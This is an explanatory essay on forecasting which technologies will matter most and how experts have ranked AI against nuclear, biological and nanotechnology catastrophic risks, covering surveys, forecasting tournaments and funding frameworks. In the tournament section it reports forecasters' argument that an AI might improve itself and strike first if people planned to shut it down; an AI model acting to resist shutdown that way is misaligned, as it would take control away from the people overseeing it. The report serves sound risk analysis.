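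Economists usually identify general-purpose technologies from patent citations, which take about a decade to accumulate. Companies advertise for people with the relevant skills much sooner, so Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, looked in job advertisements for signs of widespread use and further invention. They wanted to find these signs early enough to help managers decide what to invest in.

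The researchers used 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. They considered 21 technologies that had appeared in the consultancy Gartner's yearly "hype cycle" of emerging technologies and that advertisers also listed as skills. These included nanotechnology, CRISPR, robotics, cloud computing, 3D printing and quantum computing. The method omitted mobile phones, one of the most important technologies of the period, because they were too broad to match with a skill.

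They calculated a *Gini coefficient*, which economists normally use for income inequality, to measure how evenly each technology's jobs were spread across industries. It is 0 if every industry has the same share and close to 1 if a single industry has all the jobs. The table shows their four indicators.

| Criterion | Indicator | Leaders in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide use | Even spread of jobs across industries | Telecommunications and robotics, with machine learning fifth |
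| Continuing improvement | Number of research jobs | Machine learning, then cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications |
| Continuing improvement | Research jobs as a share of the technology's jobs | Mostly technologies with few jobs overall, but machine learning was above 10% |
| Invention in other fields | Even spread of research jobs across industries | Machine learning, with cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications also high |

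Machine learning was the only technology near the top on all four indicators. Jobs in nanotechnology, CRISPR and quantum computing were concentrated in a few industries. The researchers concluded that machine learning and several related data technologies were more likely than the other candidates to be general-purpose. They also found that their indicators helped predict patents five years later, after they accounted for earlier patents.

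This ranking looks good in late 2026. Hundreds of millions of people use products that rely on machine learning, while 3D printing, blockchain and virtual reality, which ranked low, remain far less important. Quantum computing and gene editing may have ranked low only because they were too young. The method was less successful within AI. Of six closely related data technologies, natural language processing was the only one that showed no sign of being general-purpose, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT, a natural language product, nine months after the study came out.

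The method also gave little warning. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning would not have stood out in the 2010 data alone. The commercial promise of machine learning became clear in 2012, and McKinsey's researchers already ranked the automation of knowledge work near the top in 2013. Job advertisements can show that a technology is spreading beyond its original industry, which is useful evidence that it is more than hype, but they can't identify a technology that employers haven't noticed yet. The indicators also measure how general a technology is, not how much better or worse it makes people's lives.

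### Counting papers

Scientists often write about a technology before companies hire for it, so some forecasters look for topics on which the number of papers is about to grow. The rules for judging such forecasts may be more valuable than the forecasts themselves. Gracia proposes that forecasters settle four things before anyone can know the outcome:

1. the date on which the forecast is made
2. the full set of candidates
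3. the rule for deciding what counts as success or failure
4. the comparison with random picks from the same candidates

Each list contains exactly 20 topics, so a forecaster can't keep adding names until one succeeds. The forecaster also publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, so that anyone can detect later changes. Gracia counts a topic as a success if its number of papers per year at least triples, and as a failure if that number falls by at least 30%. Counting failures matters because a forecaster could find more successes by choosing riskier topics.

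Gracia first tried some simple methods on biomedical papers, choosing 20 topics a year for six years.

| Method | Successes out of 120 | Failures out of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random picks from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Topics with the most papers | 0 | 5 |
| Topics with the fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| "Burst detection", which looks for sudden surges | 45 | 10 |

Picking the fastest-growing topics produced twelve times as many successes as picking at random, but also more than four times as many failures. The experts whose importance ratings followed the news may have run a similar risk, because a topic that has just grown quickly can easily decline.

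Gracia's own detection program had 85 successes and 3 failures. Random picks from its narrower set of candidates would have had 26.7 successes and 15.1 failures on average. But Gracia developed the program over several months while knowing how these topics had turned out. A company in which Gracia has a financial interest sells the program's lists and has not published how the program works. Better evidence will come from six sealed lists, five of which are due to be judged in early 2029 and one in early 2030.

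Gracia judged the eight research funders by the same rules. Their most-funded topics succeeded in 20.8% to 35.8% of cases and failed in 10.0% to 21.7%, compared with 22.3% and 12.6% for chance. Matching by exact name puts funders at a disadvantage, because scientists often describe a new idea in different words.

However, the funders often backed the program's successful topics before the program listed them, typically by two to five years. The funders seem to have supported many new topics early without concentrating on those that would grow fastest.

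Growth in papers is a poor substitute for impact. One of the program's three failures was Covid-19, because scientists wrote fewer papers about it as the pandemic passed. Gracia also tested whether a strong early signal could distinguish 109 drugs that survived from 16 that were abandoned. The signal did no better than chance. All these results come from biomedicine, so they can't show whether a similar program could rank biotechnology against computing. But anyone who publishes a list of technologies could follow the same rules, however they chose the technologies.

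### Forecasts that update continuously

Japan surveyed its experts about every five years, and between two surveys the internet went from little known to headline news. The National Research Council recommended *persistent forecasting*, in which new evidence changes the forecast as soon as it arrives. Its committee compared three forecasting systems with this ideal.

Britain's Delta Scan drew on more than 250 experts to produce 100 short papers about the next 50 years. It covered many fields, but its organisers had to repeat the whole process to update it. X2, run by the Institute for the Future, let experts post and rate early signs of change at any time, and used online games to explore their effects. Too few people rated each forecast for the averages to mean much.

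TechCast, launched in 1998, came closest to producing a ranking. About 100 experts estimated when people would widely adopt each technology, how large its market would be and how confident they were. The results updated immediately when an expert submitted a new answer. Market size puts medicine and computing on the same scale, which Japan's separate panels did not do. But it can be very different from impact. For example, what people pay for chatbots differs from how much they value them. TechCast's administrators also chose the topics, so the experts could easily miss a technology the administrators overlooked.

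The committee compared the systems' methods but not the accuracy of their forecasts. Continuous updating can also make accuracy harder to judge, because a system that changes its forecast every week will eventually produce a correct one on almost any question. Its organisers need to save dated copies of the forecasts and decide in advance which ones will be scored.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions with probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran one from 2011 to 2015 with five teams and a control group. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it had hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone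 in 2013. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, identified *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of high accuracy.

The tournament used the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that networks will have more impact than biotechnology, and a 30% chance of the reverse. If networks do have more impact, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If biotechnology does, the score is 0.98. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

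Scoring people this way avoids a weakness of the Delphi surveys, which relied on experts to rate their own knowledge. It also rewards forecasters who admit doubt, since a wrong forecast made with 95% confidence scores much worse than one made with 60%. But most of the questions had answers within a year, and the organisers chose questions for which a sensible forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to predicting how a technology will change society over 30 years, and it takes decades to find out whether it does. Organisers have since held tournaments on longer-term questions, including the risks from AI.

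### Comparing two at a time

Asking people to compare technologies in pairs would fix another weakness of the Japanese surveys, which is that a health expert and a computing expert can both call their own topics "extremely important" without disagreeing. In a paired comparison, both would have to say whether a cancer treatment or a pocket computer will matter more.

Scoring a ranking by pairs also shows where it went wrong. The imaginary panel that put biotechnology first and AI last ordered four of its ten pairs correctly. Each of the six pairs it got wrong compared a computing technology with either biotechnology or nanotechnology.

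Five technologies make 10 pairs, McKinsey's twelve make 66, and the 1,072 topics in Japan's 1996 survey make more than half a million. Each person can compare a small sample of the pairs, and the organisers can then combine the answers with the *Bradley–Terry model*. The model gives each technology a strength. If two technologies have strengths s₁ and s₂, the chance that the first wins is s₁/(s₁ + s₂). A technology with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons.

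The result would still be an average of opinions. Biologists could favour biology, so the organisers would need a mixed panel. People can also be inconsistent, for instance by putting batteries above robots, robots above gene editing and gene editing above batteries. This is useful to know because it suggests they have no clear order in mind.

### A question that could be scored

Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a forecast usually needs a precise target that people can check without ambiguity. "Which technology will matter most?" doesn't meet that standard. The table shows one way to make it scoreable, using invented candidates and dates.

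| Part of the question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | AI models that write text or software; gene editing; mRNA medicines; quantum computers; humanoid robots; batteries for cars and power grids |
| Yardstick | How much worse off Americans would have been in 2036 with the best alternative to each technology, in dollars, with a fixed value for each year of healthy life |
| Dates | Forecasts close on 31 January 2027, and judges decide in 2037 |
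| Judges | Fifteen economists, historians and doctors who have not seen the forecasts |
| Answer | For each of the 15 pairs, the probability that the first technology outranks the second |
| Close calls | A pair counts only if at least ten judges agree on the order |
| Chance level | Half of the pairs in the right order, or an average Brier score of 0.5 |
| Omissions | A separate probability that a technology outside the list will outrank all six |

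This yardstick is close to Fogel's, and the judges would have to make similarly uncertain assumptions about what people would have used instead. Requiring ten of them to agree prevents a forecaster from gaining or losing points on a pair that nobody can settle. Because the yardstick subtracts harm from benefit, a technology that did enormous good and equal harm would score zero, so a government worried about dangers would need a second question about harm alone.

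If all 15 pairs counted, a random order would get 7.5 right on average. Only 20 of the 720 possible orders get at least 13 pairs right, so chance would produce a result that good less than 3% of the time. But the pairs are not independent. A forecaster who badly underrates AI could get five of them wrong through that one mistake. One good result would therefore be weak evidence of skill, and the organisers would need to run the exercise with many different lists.

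Chance is also too easy a standard, because someone who assumed that nothing would change might order most of the pairs correctly. Batteries, for example, are already far more widely used than quantum computers. Before the contest begins, the judges should therefore rank the same six technologies by their impact in 2026. Forecasters would show foresight only if they beat that ranking, especially on pairs whose order changed.

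Ten years is a long time to wait for results, so the organisers could also ask forecasters to predict the ranking for 2029 and 2032. This would give them earlier feedback, but it would favour those who rank fast-spreading technologies highly. Electricity and computers both took decades to raise productivity, so a forecaster who was right about a slow technology could look wrong at both dates.

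## How have experts ranked AI against other catastrophic risks?

Some experts have compared technologies, usually AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons, by how likely they are to kill huge numbers of people rather than by how useful they are. The first well-known comparison gave no probabilities. Later ones gave figures such as 0.074%, but nobody has yet been able to check the most important ones.

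### Bill Joy's warning

Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication. An engineered germ or a tiny machine that copies itself could keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes once. Joy thought these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction because small groups and even individuals could use them without huge facilities.

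Joy therefore ranked all three above nuclear weapons, but he didn't rank them against one another. A reply in *The Invisible Future* compared him with Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer, who had also warned about the dangers of a technology they understood as experts. The comparison fits Joy's warning about robots better than his other two warnings, since he was a computer scientist, not a biologist or chemist.

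### The 2008 survey

Eight years later, in July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute collected numerical estimates through an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked each participant for a best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the medians from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

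| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
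| Any cause | Not given | Not given | 19% |

The experts ranked AI joint first as a likely cause of extinction but seventh out of eight as a likely cause of a million deaths. They ranked natural pandemics second for a million deaths and seventh for extinction. The rank correlation between the million-death and extinction rankings is almost exactly zero, so neither helps predict the other. A ranking of "catastrophic risks" therefore means very little without a stated threshold for how large a catastrophe has to be.

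The order changes because the respondents thought some disasters were more likely than others to stop short of extinction. They gave AI a 5% chance of killing at least a billion people and the same chance of killing everyone, which suggests they expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, they put the chance of at least a million deaths at 1,200 times the chance of extinction.

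Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results cautiously. They don't say how many people answered. They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the true medians would be lower. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are also more likely than most scientists to expect them. The organisers chose the list of risks, and respondents proposed additions such as a totalitarian world government and disasters caused by climate change. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first.

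### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates since then are from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an *existential catastrophe* by about 2120. Such a catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. He put the chance at 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.01% for natural pandemics, with a total of about one in six for all causes. In a passage quoted in *xrisk questions*, a collection of published estimates, Ord warns that the numbers are not precise and are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

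Ord ranked AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural pandemics in the same order as the 2008 respondents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he worked at the same institute as Sandberg and Bostrom. He put the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, whereas the 2008 median for AI was five times the median for nuclear war.

### Where did nanotechnology go?

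Molecular nanotechnology had tied with AI in 2008, but Ord gave it no separate estimate. Its ranking had fallen gradually. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* still included nanotechnology, at 0.01%, and gave AI a range of 0 to 10%.

Nobody had built an assembler, but that explains little by itself, because twelve years without one are weak evidence about a risk that runs to 2100. If the danger was the same in each of the 92 years after the survey, someone who began with an estimate of 5% should have lowered it only to about 4.4% by 2020. The lack of intermediate steps was better evidence. By 2020 researchers had produced better coatings and smaller transistors but not even a crude assembler, while AI programs had beaten the world's best Go players and begun to write passable prose. Drexler had also argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing wouldn't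 need machines that copy themselves freely. That made a runaway accident less plausible, but it did little to reduce the concern about nanotechnology weapons, which the 2008 respondents had thought ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction.

Fashion probably also played a part. Nobody seems to have asked the 2008 respondents whether they had changed their minds, and later organisers mostly stopped asking about nanotechnology. Some of the worry about nanotechnology may also now be counted under AI. Forecasters in 2022 mentioned "nanobots" as one way AI might kill everyone. Someone who thinks that only a superintelligent AI could design an assembler can reasonably count the danger as an AI risk, much as market researchers could count a chip under either nanotechnology or computing.

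By 2020, the evidence justified ranking nanotechnology well below AI. But organisers stopped asking experts about nanotechnology altogether, which the evidence didn't justify, so nobody can tell how far experts lowered their estimates or why.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison so far ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

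Forecasters first worked alone, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and each team wrote up its best arguments for high and low estimates. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because outcomes as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring* for questions beyond 2030, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. A forecaster who believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction can still score well by correctly predicting that the typical superforecaster will say 0.4%. The method encourages people to understand those they disagree with. But if everyone in a group shares a mistake, people who know the group well will score highly without being any closer to the truth.

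The table shows median forecasts for 2100. "Domain experts" are specialists in the risk named in each row, except in the last row, which covers all of them.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
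| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Of the four risks, domain experts and superforecasters both rank AI as the most likely to cause extinction and natural pathogens as the least likely. They differ only on the order of nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four items, a random order would agree at least that closely one time in six. The domain experts' estimates are much higher, at about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear weapons and a hundred times for engineered pathogens.

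The two groups disagreed about which risk was most likely to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while the domain experts' figures put AI ahead. For extinction, the superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear weapons, for much the same reason as in 2008. They thought about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. Teams pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and probably spare people on remote islands.

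Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI as the greatest risk, but Ord made it a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters about five times. They also disagreed about whether engineered pandemics are more dangerous than nuclear war. Ord rated them 33 times as dangerous, and the superforecasters one-seventh as dangerous. These figures conflict with Rose Hadshar's suggestion, in a summary written with the Institute, that the two agree about the ratios between risks.

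### Different judges for different risks

The domain experts' columns have the same flaw as Japan's Delphi surveys, because a different panel judged each risk. About 30 people gave the figures for AI, 13 gave those for nuclear weapons and only seven gave those for pathogens. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction. In the separate panels, however, the biologists' 1% for engineered pathogens is almost twice the nuclear specialists' 0.55%, though with panels this small, two or three different recruits could have reversed that order.

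The specialists may also have rated their own subject highly, as Japanese materials scientists did. Nuclear specialists' median estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction was 0.55%, compared with 0.19% among experts from other fields.

Recruitment also complicates the experts' rankings. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement had been discussing extinction from AI for years. Williams notes that eight of the 14 biology experts who started were graduate students, and that the group doesn't represent the field. The superforecasters' ranking is therefore probably the most useful, since the same people judged every risk, even though they knew less about each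 one.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

After four months of paid argument, neither group had moved the other much. The teams' write-ups give some idea of why.

Forecasters disagreed about the base rate for nuclear catastrophe. Most counted zero catastrophes in 77 years, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell below the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Others started from one or two hostile uses and extrapolated to a catastrophe. One team noted that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold or more. Forecasters also disagreed about *nuclear winter*, the untestable theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. On biological weapons, sceptics asked why any government would want a weapon it couldn't aim, and others replied that this might not deter terrorists.

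The sceptics doubted that an AI system could reach the millions of people who live in remote places, and expected humans to defend themselves. The worried forecasters answered that an AI system might improve itself until it could reach them, and might have a reason to act first if people planned to shut it down. Part of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk would be if cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement must be about what such AI would do.

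Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, and did so more freely when the outcome wouldn't be known soon enough to embarrass them. They report in support that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were. Participants gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled waiting over a week for replies and forgetting the argument in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

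People who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates for every risk. The five AI experts who did this best put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts generally. Anyone who trusts this measure, called reciprocal scoring, has reason to favour the lower figures. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent a lot of time talking to one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

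There are two reasons to trust the experts' ranking of the risks more than the probabilities they gave. First, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and this general pessimism doesn't change the ranking. Second, the probabilities depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experienced forecasters would probably be less easily swayed, but nobody has tested how much less.

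### The first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes of the four of these questions that were about AI progress.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
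| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by much more, and overestimated climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

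The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in clean energy, so a panel that ranked the two by expected progress in 2022 would have put AI too low. Desirability bias might explain the optimism about clean energy, but six questions are too few to establish that. In the earlier test on energy costs, by contrast, experts expected prices to fall more slowly than they did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

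Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-run risk, including extinction, so it did not show whose long-term views to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. The worried and unworried forecasters had given similar answers to most of the short-run questions, so those questions could not distinguish the two groups. The date on which AI wins a maths medal is also weak evidence of whether a much more capable AI would turn against people.

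### AI against electricity and the printing press

In June 2025 the Institute began a monthly survey of AI researchers, economists, company staff and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The median expert expected it to match a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would matter at least that much and a 32% chance that it would match a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. The public's figures were 43% and 22%. Experts also gave a 16% chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder.

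Almost no experts between 1970 and 2010 gave a dated comparative ranking like this one. But it compares AI with technologies whose effects are already known, so it doesn't show whether AI will matter more than gene editing. It also counts every kind of impact, and a technology can have as much impact as electricity did without posing a catastrophic risk.

The panel helps test whether experts are too optimistic about their own field. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts gave much the same forecasts, with statistically significant differences in only 7.8% of comparisons, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Profession doesn't seem to explain why panel members disagreed.

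The World Economic Forum's yearly survey is broader. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, over 1,300 experts and leaders rated the severity of 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years and biodiversity loss second. Like Japan's, these are importance ratings without probabilities, and "severity" can include lost jobs as well as lost lives. The Forum also groups biological, chemical and nuclear dangers as one risk, so its list can't show which of them respondents rank above AI.

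### Who has been right about AI lately?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts made over the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

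Mathematics produced the largest misses. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel had given AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030. The same panel expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions, by the end of 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, more optimistic than most, had expected only 32% by the end of that year.

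Todd had a reason to conclude that others were too cautious, because he had published an argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to include, although he marked his own harshly too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favorable assessment. In a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other tests were fairly close. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters seem to have been fairly accurate about a year ahead, but not beyond that.

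Todd found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated what it would be able to do. Forecasting a catastrophe requires judging both AI's abilities and their impact, as well as whether safeguards will hold. The underestimates of AI's abilities are therefore a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low, but they aren't enough to work out by how much.

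### Scoring a risk that nobody should wait for

Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if AI caused human extinction, and even if it didn't, it would be almost impossible to tell which forecast was better. Superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 97%. If no such extinction occurs, someone who initially trusted both groups equally should put the probability that the superforecasters were right at just under 51%. The ranking of the risks would be even harder to score than the probabilities, because AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons would all be tied at zero extinctions.

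Warnings can also make forecasts harder to judge. If Joy's essay or Ord's book persuades governments to take precautions that work, the forecast will look like a false alarm, as early warnings about costly medical devices did in Britain. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

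Forecasts of smaller disasters can stand in for forecasts of extinction, because they can be checked against clear answers. The tournament asked whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and superforecasters put the chance at 4%. But ranking risks of smaller disasters is different from ranking risks of extinction. In 2008, the ranking of risks by their chance of killing a million people had no relation to the ranking by their chance of causing extinction.

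Evaluators can already check some forecasts for consistency. Williams reports that biology experts and superforecasters both estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, and the experts' estimate was more than twice as high. Yet the experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. The experts' two answers may be compatible if they were thinking of later decades, laboratory accidents or an AI system that releases a germ. Otherwise, they need to revise at least one answer.

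Conditional forecasts break a long-run risk into parts, some of which can be checked soon. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. An evaluator can check whether AI has gained those abilities without waiting for an epidemic. The forecasts also show that the risks from AI and biotechnology overlap. If AI makes an epidemic five times as likely, anyone ranking the two technologies has to decide which one to count the added risk under.

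Experiments can settle other parts. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices do laboratory biology. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes how forecasters predicted the result and how they expected it to change their estimates of biological risk. Those estimates moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the result and one another's forecasts. Four months of argument in 2022 had not had this effect, though the groups and questions were different, and agreement doesn't prove that the new estimates are right.

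AI systems may soon make such exercises easy to run. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones. Like human forecasters, they lack feedback on predictions about extinction.

The best remaining hope is to find near-term questions on which the two camps expect different answers. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for the questions due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The worried half of the group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical half put it at 0.12%. The 2022 tournament already included one question that separates its groups. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will say by 2030 that human-level AI exists, and domain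 experts gave 9%. If he does say so, that would favour the experts' view of timing by nine to one, but it would not show whether such an AI is likely to kill anyone.

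## How much weight should such rankings carry in deciding AI's priority?

Governments and charities have to divide their money now, without waiting until 2100 to find out whose estimates of AI's dangers were right. Even a perfect ranking would settle only part of that decision, because the technology that will matter most isn't always the one where extra money or work does the most good.

### From importance to the next pound

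Smartphones changed daily life more than almost any other invention of the past thirty years. A charity that had foreseen this in 1996 would have had little reason to fund them, because companies were going to build them anyway. Charities often have more reason to fund protection against a dangerous technology, since companies gain little from paying for safety that mostly benefits other people.

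80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice, compares problems by three factors. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines *scale* as how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. *Solvability*, also called tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. *Neglectedness* is how little money or labour already goes into the problem. Multiplying scale by solvability, then dividing by current spending, gives the benefit of each extra pound.

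The figures below are invented.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of solving it | £1,000 billion | £100 billion |
| Share that doubling the effort would solve | 1% | 5% |
| Current spending | £10 billion | £100 million |
| Benefit per extra pound | £1 | £50 |

Problem A is ten times as important as problem B, but the next pound does fifty times as much good if spent on B. B's advantage shrinks as its funding grows, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. On that assumption, B would lose its advantage once spending on it reached £5 billion.

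Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hard to solve. Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes work on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have avoided a problem for bad reasons.

As with lists of technologies, the result depends on how broadly people define each item. "Malaria" will score better than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of global health. "AI" is one of the least neglected subjects in the world, with companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but preventing AI disasters attracts far less money. The grantmakers' totals for 2025 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million, which includes some double counting and excludes AI companies' own spending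 on safety. An official who reads that AI ranks first could conclude that it needs no more money, or that one part of it needs much more.

### What an imperfect ranking is worth

A simple model shows how much the errors in real rankings matter. Suppose that expert ratings and true impact are jointly normal with correlation r, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line. The ratings are perfect if r is 1 and worthless if it is 0. Nobody has measured r for expert ratings of technologies, so every value used here is an assumption.

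The ratings put a random pair of technologies in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A technology's expected true position is r times its rated position, both measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Assumed r | Random pairs in the right order | Expected true position of a technology rated 2 standard deviations above average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | Average |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.6 above |
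| 0.5 | 67% | 1 above |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.6 above |

If expert ratings correlate with actual impact at r = 0.5, a funder should expect only half of a technology's apparent lead to be real. A technology rated two standard deviations above average still has about a 12% chance of being below average. The ranking is still useful, because picking the top-rated technology instead of a random one achieves, on average, a fraction r of the gain that perfect knowledge would have given, or half in this case.

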